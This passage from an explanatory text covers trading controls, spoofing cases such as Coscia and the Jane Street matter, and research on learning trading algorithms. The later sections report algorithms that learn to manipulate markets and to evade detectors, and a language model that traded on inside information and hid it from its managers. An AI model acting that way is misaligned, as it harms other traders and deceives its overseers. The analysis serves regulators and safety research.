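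This evidence is thin, consisting of one trader's remark and an audit finding, with no count of how often the warnings appeared. Neither regulator attributes the 2022 error to alert fatigue. A trader who had never seen the pop-up might also have given up on reading 711 messages, or trusted the field that displayed 58 million. Fewer false warnings would not have solved either problem.

### When a block stops a legitimate trade

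Hard blocks can also cause losses by stopping correct orders, as happened at Citigroup in May 2018. A client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares in one company from another bank to Citigroup. This required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number of shares at the day's closing price, and the two orders should have cancelled each other out. The exchange rejected both because they exceeded its limit of €20 million per order.

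Staff noticed that the exchange had rejected the purchase, so they split it into two smaller orders. Only one of these, for 2 million shares at any price, reached the closing auction in time. Staff didn't see until the auction was over that the exchange had also rejected the sale. Citigroup had bought 2 million shares without selling any, which pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning and the bank lost $2.7 million.

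The situation was urgent, and a procedure for releasing a blocked order would have been too slow if it took more than a few minutes. But the limit was only part of the problem. Citigroup's software didn't check orders against the exchange's limit before sending them, and its monitoring screen didn't show that the purchase and the sale belonged together. The bank later changed the software to keep its orders within exchange limits.

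Blocking only part of a trade can be worse than blocking all of it. On 2 May 2022, PTE's hard blocks removed 58 stocks from the basket and let 291 through. If the basket had been a genuine hedge, it would have reached the market without its largest orders. A limit on the whole basket avoids this because it blocks either all the orders or none of them.

The 2022 loss was about 18 times the 2018 loss. A limit that prevented one error like the 2022 one would therefore save money even if it needlessly blocked 17 trades and each block cost as much as the 2018 loss. A $4 billion basket limit would probably block far fewer, because even the full $1.075 billion position that the trader expected to see on the risk screen was only about a quarter of the limit.

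The choice is harder for tighter limits, which block more correct orders. CitiSmart suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, the desk responsible raised this limit from 5% to 15%. That was defensible, because prices might often have moved more than 5% while correct orders were being filled. But nobody reviewed the limit for the next two years, and it was still 15% on the day of the error. It suspended only eight of the orders, and the PRA concluded that a 5% limit would have significantly reduced the amount sold. Citigroup could have set the limit to return to 5% on a fixed date unless someone renewed the increase.

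## Manipulation built from orders that each pass the limits

Unlike Knight Capital and Citigroup, which sent orders by mistake, a manipulator acts deliberately and can keep each order within the firm's limits on price, size and message rate, because the harm comes from how the orders work together. Supervisors then have to find the pattern in the trading records and work out its purpose. US prosecutors did this in a criminal case about orders that a trader cancelled, and India's securities regulator is still trying to do it in a case about executed trades.

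### One cycle in copper futures

Since 2010, US law has banned spoofing in futures markets, where people trade contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The statute describes spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud for about ten weeks of trading in 2011. The Seventh Circuit upheld his conviction on appeal in *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), which explains how his programs worked.

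The programs placed a small order, sometimes for only five contracts, at the price Coscia wanted. They then placed large orders, sometimes for 50 contracts or more, on the other side of the order book. In one cycle, Coscia offered to sell five copper contracts at 32755, which was above the market price, and then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. The table uses these prices, but the sizes of the large orders, and all of the other traders' orders, are invented.

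| Price | Buyers before | Sellers before | Buyers after | Sellers after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32760 | | 12 | | 12 |
| 32755 | | 5 (Coscia) | | 5 (Coscia) |
| 32750 | | | 50 (Coscia) | |
| 32745 | | | 50 (Coscia) | |
| 32740 | 10 | | 60 (50 Coscia) | |
| 32735 | 14 | | 14 | |

Before the large orders, buyers wanted 24 contracts and sellers offered 17. Afterwards, buyers seemed to want 174, and the highest bid had risen from 32740 to 32750. A program that forecasts prices from this imbalance would predict a rise and might quickly buy at 32755, where Coscia was offering to sell five contracts.

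Coscia sold his five contracts at 32755 and then did the same in reverse. He placed an order to buy five at 32750, followed by sell orders for 184 contracts, first at 32770 and then at 32765. The apparent surplus of sellers pushed the price down. He bought his five contracts, and the program cancelled the large orders. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second.

If the prices are in hundredths of a cent per pound and a contract covers 25,000 pounds, as is usual for US copper futures, this cycle earned $62.50. Coscia made $1.4 million in total, which would take about 22,400 such cycles. That fits the court's account of tens of thousands of repetitions and more than 450,000 large orders.

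Most of the pre-trade controls described earlier would have let these orders through. Their prices were all within 0.1% of one another, so a price collar would not have blocked any of them. The cycle needed only about a dozen messages, including cancellations. An exposure limit might have stopped the largest orders, which put up to $50 million at risk, but Coscia could have stayed under such a limit by using smaller decoys.

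### Fill rates, cancellation rules and a programmer's testimony

To convict Coscia of spoofing, prosecutors had to prove that he already intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. Much of their evidence was statistical:

| | Small orders | Large orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share filled on the Intercontinental Exchange | About 52% | 0.5% |
| Share filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |

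Coscia's small orders were therefore about 100 times as likely to execute as his large ones on the first exchange, and about 445 times as likely on the second. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, while other traders' ratios were between 0.9 and 2.6.

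Prosecutors also had direct evidence. Jeremiah Park, who wrote the programs, testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. The programs cancelled a large order in any of three cases:

- a set time had passed, usually measured in milliseconds;
- part of the large order had executed;
- the small order had executed completely.

Coscia had not set similar rules for the small orders. When US regulators asked him why, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial, he argued that the large orders were real and that anyone could trade against them, as other traders did thousands of times. The Seventh Circuit answered that he had created a false impression of where the market was moving by placing orders he never intended to fill. He was sentenced to three years in prison.

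Among the victims, the trading firm Citadel lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, while a witness from XTX Markets estimated his firm's losses in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. The trades were anonymous and spread over several exchanges, so the court accepted that nobody could reasonably calculate the total loss and that Coscia's gain could be used in its place at sentencing.

### Why frequent cancellation proves nothing

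Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and that nothing tangible separated his cancellations from theirs. His own cancellation rate was lower than the one he gave for the industry. On the Intercontinental Exchange he placed 6,782 small orders and 24,814 large ones, and the fill rates imply that about 88% of these orders went unfilled. A regulator that looked for spoofers by their cancellation rates would therefore have investigated many market makers before him.

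Suppose a market maker offers to buy and to sell ten contracts, and replaces both quotes whenever the price moves. If the price moves 49 times before anyone trades with the market maker, it cancels 98 quotes. It was willing to trade on each of those quotes while they were current, and cancelled them because the price had moved. Coscia's program, by contrast, cancelled a large order as soon as the order began to execute.

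The second half of Coscia's argument fails because the difference was visible in his trading. A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Coscia used two sizes, with very different cancellation rates.

The Seventh Circuit also distinguished spoofing from legal orders that expire or execute under set conditions, such as a fill-or-kill order, which the exchange cancels unless it can execute in full immediately. According to the court, traders cancel legal orders only because of something that happens after they place them, and never intend to fill spoofing orders. This distinction is not quite enough, because Coscia's programs also waited for something to happen before they cancelled. A better test is whether the program would have let the order execute in full under any realistic circumstances.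 A market maker's quote can execute in full if somebody accepts the price, but Coscia's three rules left almost no realistic way for his spoofing orders to do so.

A harder case would be a trader who places a large order that he is content to have filled but also hopes will move the price. The court did not have to decide such a case, because the law so clearly prohibits what Coscia did.

### Buying shares to move an index

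Executed trades can also mislead other traders. In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused Jane Street, a US firm that trades with its own money, of trading shares to move an index and profit on options. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces the 105-page interim order.

The Bank Nifty index tracks the shares of 12 Indian banks. A call option on the index gains value when it rises, and a put option gains value when it falls. On the day an option expires, its value depends on where the index closes.

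SEBI calculated that on 17 January 2024, an expiry day, turnover in the options was 353 times turnover in the 12 banks' shares, after converting the options into the amount of shares with the same exposure to the index. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while 4,675 traded the shares of all three of the largest banks. Many options traders accepted the index level without questioning it, so anyone who could move the share prices could change what those traders were willing to pay.

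SEBI describes Jane Street's trading that day, its most profitable in these options, in two stages:

| | 9:15 to 11:47 | 11:49 to 15:30 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank shares and futures | Bought ₹43.7 billion | Sold ₹53.7 billion | Loss of ₹0.6 billion |
| Options on the index | Took positions worth ₹321 billion that gain if the index falls | Closed some and let the rest expire | Profit of ₹7.3 billion |

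According to SEBI, the morning purchases held the index up, so Jane Street could buy puts cheaply and sell calls at high prices. The afternoon sales then pushed the index down, which made the puts more valuable and the calls less so. The options profit, about $86 million at the exchange rate of July 2025, was 12 times the loss on the shares and futures.

The difference in size explains why this could pay. If the index falls by 1%, a firm with these positions loses about ₹0.44 billion on the shares and futures and gains about ₹3.2 billion on the options. It can therefore afford to trade shares at bad prices, as long as doing so moves the index. (These figures hold only for small movements, because an option's sensitivity changes as the index moves.)

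Jane Street bought ICICI Bank shares that morning in 34,673 trades averaging about ₹128,000 ($1,500) each. A limit on the size of single orders would not have stopped purchases this small. A limit on the firm's total exposure would have constrained the firm only if it was lower than the positions the firm wanted to take.

### How strong SEBI's evidence is

SEBI has good evidence that Jane Street's trading was large enough to affect prices. The firm accounted for about 16% to 25% of the value traded in all but one of the bank shares it bought that morning. Its turnover in shares and futures was five times the previous day's. According to extracts from the order in TaxTMI (2025), the index rose by more than 600 points, or 1.3%, in the first eight minutes of trading. Jane Street bought ₹5.7 billion of the six largest banks' shares and futures in those minutes. But the index had just opened 3%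 lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank, so some of the rise may have been an ordinary rebound.

SEBI's measure of price pressure is less convincing. It takes the change in price from the previous trade to each trade, and adds up these changes separately for Jane Street and for everyone else. In ICICI Bank, the changes added up to +₹1,653 for Jane Street's purchases and −₹1,659 for the rest of the market's trades, although the share cost only about ₹990 and fell by ₹6.45 over the period.

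Totals this large can arise without any lasting effect on the price. In the order book from the opening section, the best buying price is €9.99 and the best selling price is €10.01. If an impatient buyer and an impatient seller take turns trading small amounts, and other traders immediately replace the orders they use up, each purchase is 2 cents above the previous trade and each sale 2 cents below it. After 1,000 rounds, the measure gives the buyer +€20 and the seller −€20, although the price has not moved. The measure shows that Jane Street was willing to pay the seller's price to buy quickly, but not how far the firm moved the market.

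SEBI started with the 30 days on which Jane Street earned most from Bank Nifty options, kept those on which options expired, and, after a closer look and one addition, settled on 18. It found the two-stage pattern on 15 of them and a different pattern of heavy trading near the close on the other three. SEBI stresses that it used profit only to select days, not as evidence of wrongdoing. But days selected this way can't show how often Jane Street traded in the same way and lost money. Knowing that would help distinguish a scheme from a risky strategy that sometimes paid off.

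### The arbitrage defence

Jane Street denies manipulation and calls its trades conventional index arbitrage, as Tiwari reports in *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*. Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling its equivalent where it is expensive. Suppose the shares in an index cost 46,600, and a firm can fix a selling price of 46,650 by buying a put option and selling a call option. If the firm buys the shares and takes the options position, it earns 50 wherever the index closes. If the index closes at 46,000, for example, the firm loses 600 on the shares and gains 650 on the options.

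An honest arbitrageur may therefore buy shares in the morning and sell them by the close, losing money on the shares and profiting on options. SEBI argues that the share and futures trades made no economic sense on their own, but the same is true of one half of any arbitrage.

The sizes are harder for Jane Street to explain. In a simple arbitrage the two sides are about equal, but here the options position was 7.3 times as large as the purchases of shares and futures. Most of it, about ₹277 billion, was in effect a bet that the index would fall. SEBI says the bet was still growing in the early afternoon, after Jane Street had begun selling its shares. Betting on a fall is legal, and may have been reasonable after HDFC Bank's results, but Jane Street would still need to explain why it was also the largest buyer of bank shares and futures that morning. Other positions or an earlier difference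 in prices, for example, might account for the mismatch.

The firm's counsel also told the tribunal that the shares sometimes moved in the opposite direction to its trades. In SEBI's own figures, for example, ICICI Bank fell while Jane Street was buying. SEBI would reply that the stock would have fallen further without those purchases. Nobody can observe what the price would have been without Jane Street, so each side has to rely on a model of how other traders would have behaved.

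### Where the case stands

SEBI's provisional order barred four Jane Street companies from the Indian market and required them to deposit ₹48.4 billion (about $570 million, according to Fortune, 2025), the amount SEBI called unlawful gains. Jane Street paid later that month, which ended the trading ban under the terms in SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025). As of September 2025, the firm was still not actively trading in India, according to NDTV Profit's *SEBI Vs Jane Street*.

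Since then the two sides have argued mainly about documents. Jane Street appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal in September 2025, saying it could not defend itself without records that SEBI was withholding. The dispute centers on two earlier reviews, one by the National Stock Exchange in November 2024 and the other by SEBI's own surveillance department a month later. Neither found proof that Jane Street's trades had influenced the index to benefit its options, according to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*. Jane Street wants to know why SEBI investigated again.

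SEBI says it has handed over everything it relied on, plus more than 10 gigabytes of data, and that Jane Street should explain its strategies. SEBI's counsel told the tribunal in October 2026 that the regulator would probably withdraw the order if the firm could convince it that there was no manipulation. The firm would therefore have to disprove an accusation, which may be acceptable for a temporary measure but would be a poor basis for a final decision. The official who wrote the order left SEBI in October 2025, before the investigation was complete, according to The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026).

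The tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October 2026, as Tiwari (2026) reported in *Jane Street appeal*. The decision concerns only the documents. No tribunal or court has yet ruled on whether Jane Street manipulated the index, and SEBI describes the matter as still under investigation.

### How surveillance looks for these patterns

To find spoofing like Coscia's, surveillance software replays the order book and searches for cases where a trader places a small order on one side and much larger ones on the other, then cancels the large orders soon after the small one executes. The software can score each case by the difference in order size, the time before cancellation and the price movement. It can also compare a trader's cancellation rates for small and large orders.

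Manipulation across markets is harder to find because surveillance software has to combine records that firms and venues often keep apart. It needs the trades in shares, futures and options, a common measure of their size, and a list of accounts under the same control. SEBI treated the four Jane Street companies as one trader. It also noted that an Indian company in the group carried out the same-day reversals in shares, which India bars foreign investors from making. A system that checked only the share trades would have found a large buyer who then sold at a small loss.

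SEBI began looking into Jane Street in April 2024 because of press reports rather than a surveillance alert. The reports covered a lawsuit in which the firm accused others of using its secret Indian options strategy. The exchange sent Jane Street a warning letter in February 2025, and SEBI imposed the ban in July, almost 18 months after the trades of January 2024. Human override of suspected manipulation can thus take months or years, far longer than the seconds within which Knight needed it.

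A known pattern is easier to search for. In September 2026, SEBI acted against two other entities that allegedly used futures trades to distort prices and profit on options in smaller stocks, according to The New Indian Express's *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

### A hundred false alarms for every true one

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose a firm sends 10 million orders, of which 1,000 are abusive, and its detector flags 99% of the abusive orders (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of the innocent ones (its specificity). The detector flags 990 abusive orders, but it also flags 1% of the 9,999,000 innocent ones. That adds 99,990 false alarms, so only about one alert in 102 is genuine.

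More generally, if *p* is the share of orders that are abusive, the share of alerts that are genuine is

sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. The table compares three detectors, assuming five minutes of review per alert.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Abusive orders found | False alarms | Genuine share of alerts | Review time |
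| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 99% | 990 | 99,990 | 1% | 8,415 hours |
| 99.9% | 99% | 999 | 99,990 | 1% | 8,416 hours |
| 60% | 99.99% | 600 | 1,000 | 37.5% | 133 hours |

The first two detectors would each need more than 1,000 people to clear a day's alerts within a day. The third needs about 17, but it misses 400 abusive orders. A firm with few reviewers, like some in the FCA's 2025 review, will be tempted to choose a detector like the third, or to buy the first and skim its alerts.

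Firms can do better by counting alerts per trader instead of reading them one by one. If false alarms occur at random, a trader with 10,000 innocent orders will have about 100 alerts, and rarely more than 130. If another trader's 10,000 orders include all 1,000 abusive ones, he will have about 1,080. Reviewers could start with him and ignore almost everyone else. This works well against someone like Coscia, who repeated the same pattern tens of thousands of times.

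Counting alerts per account works less well against a manipulator who spreads the abusive orders over 100 accounts, each with 10,000 orders in total. Each account would then have about 110 alerts, which is within normal variation. False alarms also aren't random. A market maker with an unusual but honest strategy may produce 1,000 alerts every day, and reviewers who have cleared it many times may not notice when its trading changes.

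Nobody knows a detector's true accuracy, because to measure it a firm would need a large set of orders whose purpose is known. Court cases provide some examples of abusive orders, but probably the crudest ones. The two reviews of Jane Street also suggest that experts with access to the same trades may disagree about whether they were abusive.

### When nobody wrote the pattern

The Seventh Circuit acknowledged that direct evidence of a person's state of mind is usually difficult or impossible to get, and that juries may infer intent from circumstances. The inference was easy in Coscia's case because somebody had to decide that large orders should be cancelled when they began to execute, and Park testified that Coscia requested this.

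The inference is much weaker for a learning algorithm. Suppose a firm rewards an algorithm only for profit, and in training the algorithm settles on a pattern of large orders and quick cancellations that resembles Coscia's. The fill rates might be identical to his, but nobody told a programmer to build a decoy, and the code does not contain the three cancellation rules. The firm intended to make money, which is legal, and the algorithm may have no intentions that a court would recognise.

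Prosecutors would have to find intent elsewhere, and could look at what people did after the algorithm was trained. If a trader kept the algorithm running after a compliance officer showed him the pattern, he knew that it would place orders only to cancel them, and a jury might reasonably treat this as intent. A firm could also apply the test suggested earlier, by replaying the algorithm's large orders in a simulation with many different continuations. If the algorithm cancels in practically all of them, and does so whenever an order starts to execute, it functions like Coscia's program. This would help show what the algorithm does, but not that anyone at the firm wanted it to.

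The law could also drop the intent requirement and prohibit orders based on their effect. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation partly does this. Its definition of manipulation covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, unless the trader had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. The main objection is that honest orders can mislead too. A market maker that withdraws large quotes after bad news may have given a false impression of demand a moment earlier. Without a broad defence for such cases, firms might quote less and spreads might widen.

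A regulator can avoid some of these difficulties by enforcing firms' systems and supervision duties described earlier, such as testing algorithms and searching orders for signs of manipulation. It can show that a firm neglected these duties without proving what anyone intended, and most of the evidence is in the firm's own documents.

These duties also give a firm a reason to examine what its algorithm has learned. If the law punished only intent, the firm would be safer not looking. Under a duty to search, failing to search is itself a breach, and once a search produces a credible alert, the firm can no longer claim that it didn't know.

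But a firm can carry out all these duties properly and still profit from an algorithm that misleads others. If penalties depend on failures of supervision, the firm may keep the money. A regulator could instead recover the gains whether or not anyone was at fault, without accusing anyone of a crime. It would first have to show that the trades were manipulative and how much of the profit came from them. SEBI took ₹48.4 billion from Jane Street before any tribunal had decided either question, and more than a year later the two sides were still arguing over which records the firm could see.

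## Training a trading algorithm to obey conduct rules

Researchers have shown in simulated markets that an algorithm rewarded only for profit can learn to spoof and to manipulate the market in other ways. To prevent this, a firm can build conduct rules into the training or put a filter around the finished algorithm, but neither approach is a complete solution.

### How an algorithm learns from rewards

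Reinforcement learning shifts a program towards actions that earned higher rewards. The best action depends on the state of the environment, which for a trading algorithm might include the shares it holds and the balance of buy and sell orders in the order book.

A common method called Q-learning estimates what each action is worth in each state:

value of an action = immediate reward + γ × value of the best next action

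Here γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose that placing a large buy order costs $1 in fees but raises the price, so the trader can then sell shares it already owns for an extra $50. With γ = 0.9, the order is worth −1 + 0.9 × 50 = $44, although the order itself earns nothing. The calculation is the same whether the trader predicted the price rise or caused it by misleading others.

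Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, used reinforcement learning to model spoofing and pinging (sending small orders to see how others respond). They gave the model trader ready-made manipulative actions, and it learned when to use them. According to *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020), a trader in this kind of model always spoofs or pings unless the market adds extra costs or fines.

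### A simulated trader that learned to spoof

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tested whether a learning algorithm would learn to spoof without being given a predefined spoofing action. His simulated exchange had 1,010 other traders. Of these, 500 placed random orders around a private valuation, and another 500 bought when the price was below their valuation and sold when it was above. The remaining ten were fast traders that predicted price movements from the order book, which made them vulnerable to spoofing.

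Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand. It bought shares, placed buy orders just below the best buying price, waited for other traders to bid the price up, then sold its shares and cancelled the orders. The program made money, mostly at the fast traders' expense, which showed that spoofing could work in this market.

He then replaced the program with a learning trader. It could buy immediately, place or refresh a waiting buy order, sell its shares, cancel its orders, or do nothing. Each action was acceptable on its own. The reward was the profit on each completed trade, minus a small fee for every message to the exchange.

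After ten simulated days of training, the learner earned an average of $61,764 a day with waiting orders for 2,500 shares, and nearly $121,000 with orders for 1,500. Its sequences of orders closely resembled the spoofing program's. An honest program that Byrd wrote for comparison earned $517 a day, less than 1% of what the learner made by spoofing. A second learner, which could neither place nor cancel waiting orders, earned $405 a day.

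### From a simulation to Nasdaq's order book

Byrd's result depends on fast traders whose reactions he programmed. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024) instead derived conditions under which a market maker's algorithm would learn to spoof. In *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, García Arenas (2025) checked a version of these conditions against data on six Nasdaq stocks.

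In the model, the market maker's best action depends on how many shares it holds and on the imbalance of the order book:

imbalance = (shares wanted at the best buying price − shares offered at the best selling price) / (the sum of the two)

The book is buy-heavy if the imbalance is above one-third, sell-heavy if it is below minus one-third, and neutral in between. In the opening section's order book, buyers wanted 500 shares at the best price and sellers offered 300, so the imbalance was 200/800 = 0.25, which is neutral. Another buy order for 200 shares at the best price would raise the imbalance to 400/1,000 = 0.4, which is buy-heavy.

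A market maker that wants to sell faster can try to make the order book buy-heavy by placing a buy order that it plans to cancel. In April 2023, an order to sell Apple shares at the best selling price had a 48% chance of executing within five seconds when the book was neutral and 58% when it was buy-heavy. For Cisco, the chance of executing within one second rose from 1.5% to 3.8%.

The market maker risks having the buy order execute first, which would leave it with even more shares to sell. A market maker that is more tolerant of holding unwanted shares will therefore manipulate more often. For all six stocks, García Arenas found a range of risk tolerances in which the most profitable strategy included manipulation. The range shrinks as the spread narrows, because each trade then earns less.

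Sometimes the market maker is better off if the misleading order executes, because it can quickly resell the shares while the book is still buy-heavy. García Arenas counts this as manipulation but not as spoofing. A firm that searches only for orders it is better off cancelling could miss this kind of manipulation.

These results describe the best strategy in a model and do not show that any live algorithm manipulates Nasdaq. They also depend on the assumption that other traders react to a planted order much as they react to an ordinary one. But they suggest that better training won't solve the problem, because manipulation is the most profitable strategy in the model and the algorithm correctly found it.

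A learner can also manipulate prices through executed trades. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained a learner on 500 simulated episodes and required it to begin and end each one with no shares. In their market, a 20-share trade has only 1.35 times the lasting price impact of a one-share trade. Twenty small purchases therefore push the price up much further than one large sale pushes it down. The learner settled on buying for 20 steps and selling everything in the last one.

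At moderate price volatility this made money on average and outperformed a method that used the correct equations but had to estimate their parameters from noisy data. At high volatility, neither was reliably profitable. The reward formula counted purchases as positive and so favoured buying from the start, which weakens the experiment as evidence of independent discovery. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the learner sold first.

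### Adding a detector to the training

Byrd also tried to train his learner not to spoof. Because nobody has an exact, programmable definition of spoofing, he trained a neural network to recognise it from examples. He cut the simulated trading records into 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions each, about 3% of which came from his spoofing program. The network scored each sequence from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning spoofing. In a test on about 522,000 sequences not used in training, it missed one case of spoofing and wrongly flagged 36 honest ones.

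Byrd used the detector in two ways. The first multiplied the reward for each profitable sale by (1 − score), so that a $100 profit with a score of 0.9 counted as $10. The second left the reward unchanged but made the learner less likely to choose an action that would make its recent orders look like spoofing. The table gives daily averages, and the last column leaves out the fast trader closest to the exchange.

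| Trader | Detector score | Trader's profit | Loss per fast trader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest program | 0.000 | $517 | $1,654 |
| Learner without the detector | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Learner with reduced rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Learner with adjusted choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

Byrd concluded that the learners he trained with the detector stayed profitable without learning to spoof. The detector scores support this, but the profit and loss figures leave room for doubt. These learners earned about 40 times as much as the honest program, and the fast traders still lost about 50 times as much to them as to the honest program. Some of the extra profit may be legitimate, since the honest program never placed waiting orders. But the learners may also have misled the fast traders in ways the detector did not recognise. Byrd acknowledges that his method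 can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises.

The detector's task was also easy because all its examples of spoofing came from variations of one program, and the simulated market had no market makers, whose constant cancellations make real spoofing hard to identify.

Neither method forbids spoofing. Multiplying the reward by (1 − score) makes a suspicious profit smaller but never turns it into a loss. At the average score of 0.755, the first learner's $61,764 would still count as about $15,100, far more than the honest program's $517. If those had been the only two strategies available, the learner would have kept spoofing.

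The second method has a similar weakness. Suppose the learner estimates one action to be worth 2 and another to be worth 1. It would choose the first 73% of the time under the formula Byrd used. If the detector gives the first action a score of 0.9, this falls to 31%, and even a score of 1 would reduce it only to 27%.

### A penalty that leaves a profit

A firm could instead subtract a fixed penalty whenever the detector flags a manipulation. Suppose a manipulation earns €100, the penalty is €500 and the detector catches 10% of cases. Manipulation is still profitable, because the algorithm gains an average of 100 − 0.10 × 500 = €50 each time. The penalty discourages manipulation only if the detector catches more than 20% of cases.

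In general, if a manipulation earns *G* and the penalty is *F*, manipulation is profitable on average when the probability of detection is below *G*/*F*. If the algorithm also forfeits the gain when caught, the threshold becomes *G*/(*G* + *F*), or about 17% in this example. *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) models an investor who similarly weighs the gains from spoofing against the expected fine, and who relies less on spoofing as the fine rises.

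A larger penalty can deter manipulation, but it can also deter honest trading. At a 10% detection rate, a penalty above €1,000 makes manipulation unprofitable on average. If the detector also wrongly flags 1% of honest trades, a €1,000 penalty costs an average of €10 per honest trade. The market maker in the opening section earned €6 by buying and reselling 300 shares, so it would lose €4 on average and learn to stop trading.

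A penalty also rewards the algorithm for avoiding detection. If a slightly different manipulation lowers the detection rate from 20% to 5%, its average gain rises from zero to €75. The algorithm will learn this variation the same way it learns to trade at better prices.

An algorithm also learns slowly from rare penalties. With a 10% detection rate, an algorithm that manipulates three times has a 73% chance of receiving no penalty. Training therefore needs many repetitions, which is feasible in a simulation but unacceptable in a real market.

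### A limit on average violations

A firm can also train an algorithm to earn as much as possible while keeping its average number of violations within a limit:

maximise E[return] subject to E[cost] ≤ *d*

E stands for the average over many runs, the cost is the number of violations, and *d* is the limit.

Suppose an honest strategy earns €1,000 a day without violations, and a manipulative one earns €3,000 a day with ten. If the firm sets *d* at two violations a day, the algorithm does best by manipulating on one day in five. It then averages €1,400 and two violations a day, using the whole allowance because every violation is profitable.

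With a limit of this kind, the firm doesn't have to guess the right penalty. Manipulation here adds €200 of profit per violation, so with perfect detection, a penalty just below €200 would change nothing and one just above it would stop the manipulation completely. Training methods for constrained problems often adjust the penalty automatically, raising it while violations exceed the limit and lowering it when they fall below.

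But an average doesn't show how violations are spread over time. An algorithm that commits 500 violations on one day and none on the next 249 also averages two a day. A compliance officer who might tolerate two minor violations a day would surely not accept 500 in an afternoon.

Setting *d* to zero would in principle rule out all violations, but the algorithm can count only those that the detector finds. If the detector catches 10% of violations, the fully manipulative strategy commits ten a day but appears to commit one. That is within the limit of two, so the algorithm could manipulate every day.

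### Filters around language-model traders

A filter that blocks forbidden orders, such as the pre-trade controls described earlier, keeps working after retraining because, unlike a penalty, it does not depend on what the algorithm has learned. In the most extreme version, Byrd's learner could not place waiting orders at all. This prevented it from spoofing, but a market maker could not do its job under the same restriction.

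Most filters are narrower and may miss a different version of the same behaviour. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested filters in a simulated order book. One limited the size of each order, so a trader could get round it by splitting a large order. A second also limited the total quantity waiting on each side of the book.

The traders were two Anthropic language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had to buy a set quantity or act as market makers. In 1,680 sessions, the only alerts came from a model accidentally trading with itself. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 market-making sessions with no filter or conduct instructions. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30, and the filters reduced it to zero.

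The filters reduced Sonnet's market-making trades by about 15%, mainly because one rule limited how many prices it could quote. The reminder had no detectable downside for Sonnet, but it made Haiku trade less and did not detectably reduce alerts. An instruction can improve a model's behaviour with little downside, but a firm can't assume that it will work equally well on another model.

Nandi and colleagues also show that a filter can make the absence of alerts meaningless. Suppose 100 shares normally wait at the best prices. If the filter blocks anything above 200 shares in total and the detector raises an alert only at 300, the detector can never raise one, whatever the trader intends.

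Automated searches also found manipulative strategies that the study's rules missed. A trained detector caught all of them, but it also flagged 15% of an honest large market maker's sessions. A detector that measures only the imbalance at the best prices would miss spoofing orders placed deep in the book. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier research that found such orders.

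Some violations leave no trace in the order book. In a 2023 experiment, a language model managing a simulated portfolio traded on inside information and concealed this from its managers. A filter on price and size would probably have let the order through. The models in TradeGauntlet had no inside information to misuse, so their results are weak evidence about this risk. In all 240 attempts, Sonnet refused to design a strategy for evading the rules. This is encouraging, but it covers only one model and one prompt.

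### Small changes that add up

A firm may keep adjusting an algorithm to new data after testing and approving it. ESMA requires a new test after any material change, which it defines as one that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Firms must also approve and record every such change, including when it was made. ESMA advises firms to consider a new test after changes such as retraining the algorithm, using a new data feed or trading in a new market.

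Small recalibrations can add up to a large change without triggering a retest. Suppose a firm retests its algorithm whenever an update increases the average size of its waiting orders by more than 5%. If every weekly update increases the size by 2%, the firm never retests. After a year, the orders are 1.02^52, or about 2.8, times as large as in the version the firm approved, and they may affect other traders very differently.

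The firm could solve this by comparing each update with the last version it tested instead of with the previous week's. The total increase would then pass 5% in the third week. The firm would need to track several measures this way, such as cancellation rates and detector scores, because an algorithm can change its behaviour without changing the size of its orders.

An algorithm that keeps learning while it trades is harder to test because it has no fixed version. A firm could instead let a copy learn in the background and release it only after testing. The live algorithm would adapt more slowly, but the firm would know which version it was running.

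The detector also needs retesting after the algorithm is retrained. If it learned to recognise spoofing from the algorithm's old trading patterns, it may miss spoofing that follows new ones. Fewer alerts could mean that the algorithm behaves better or that the detector has become less accurate.

### Jonathan Hall's proposals for deep trading agents

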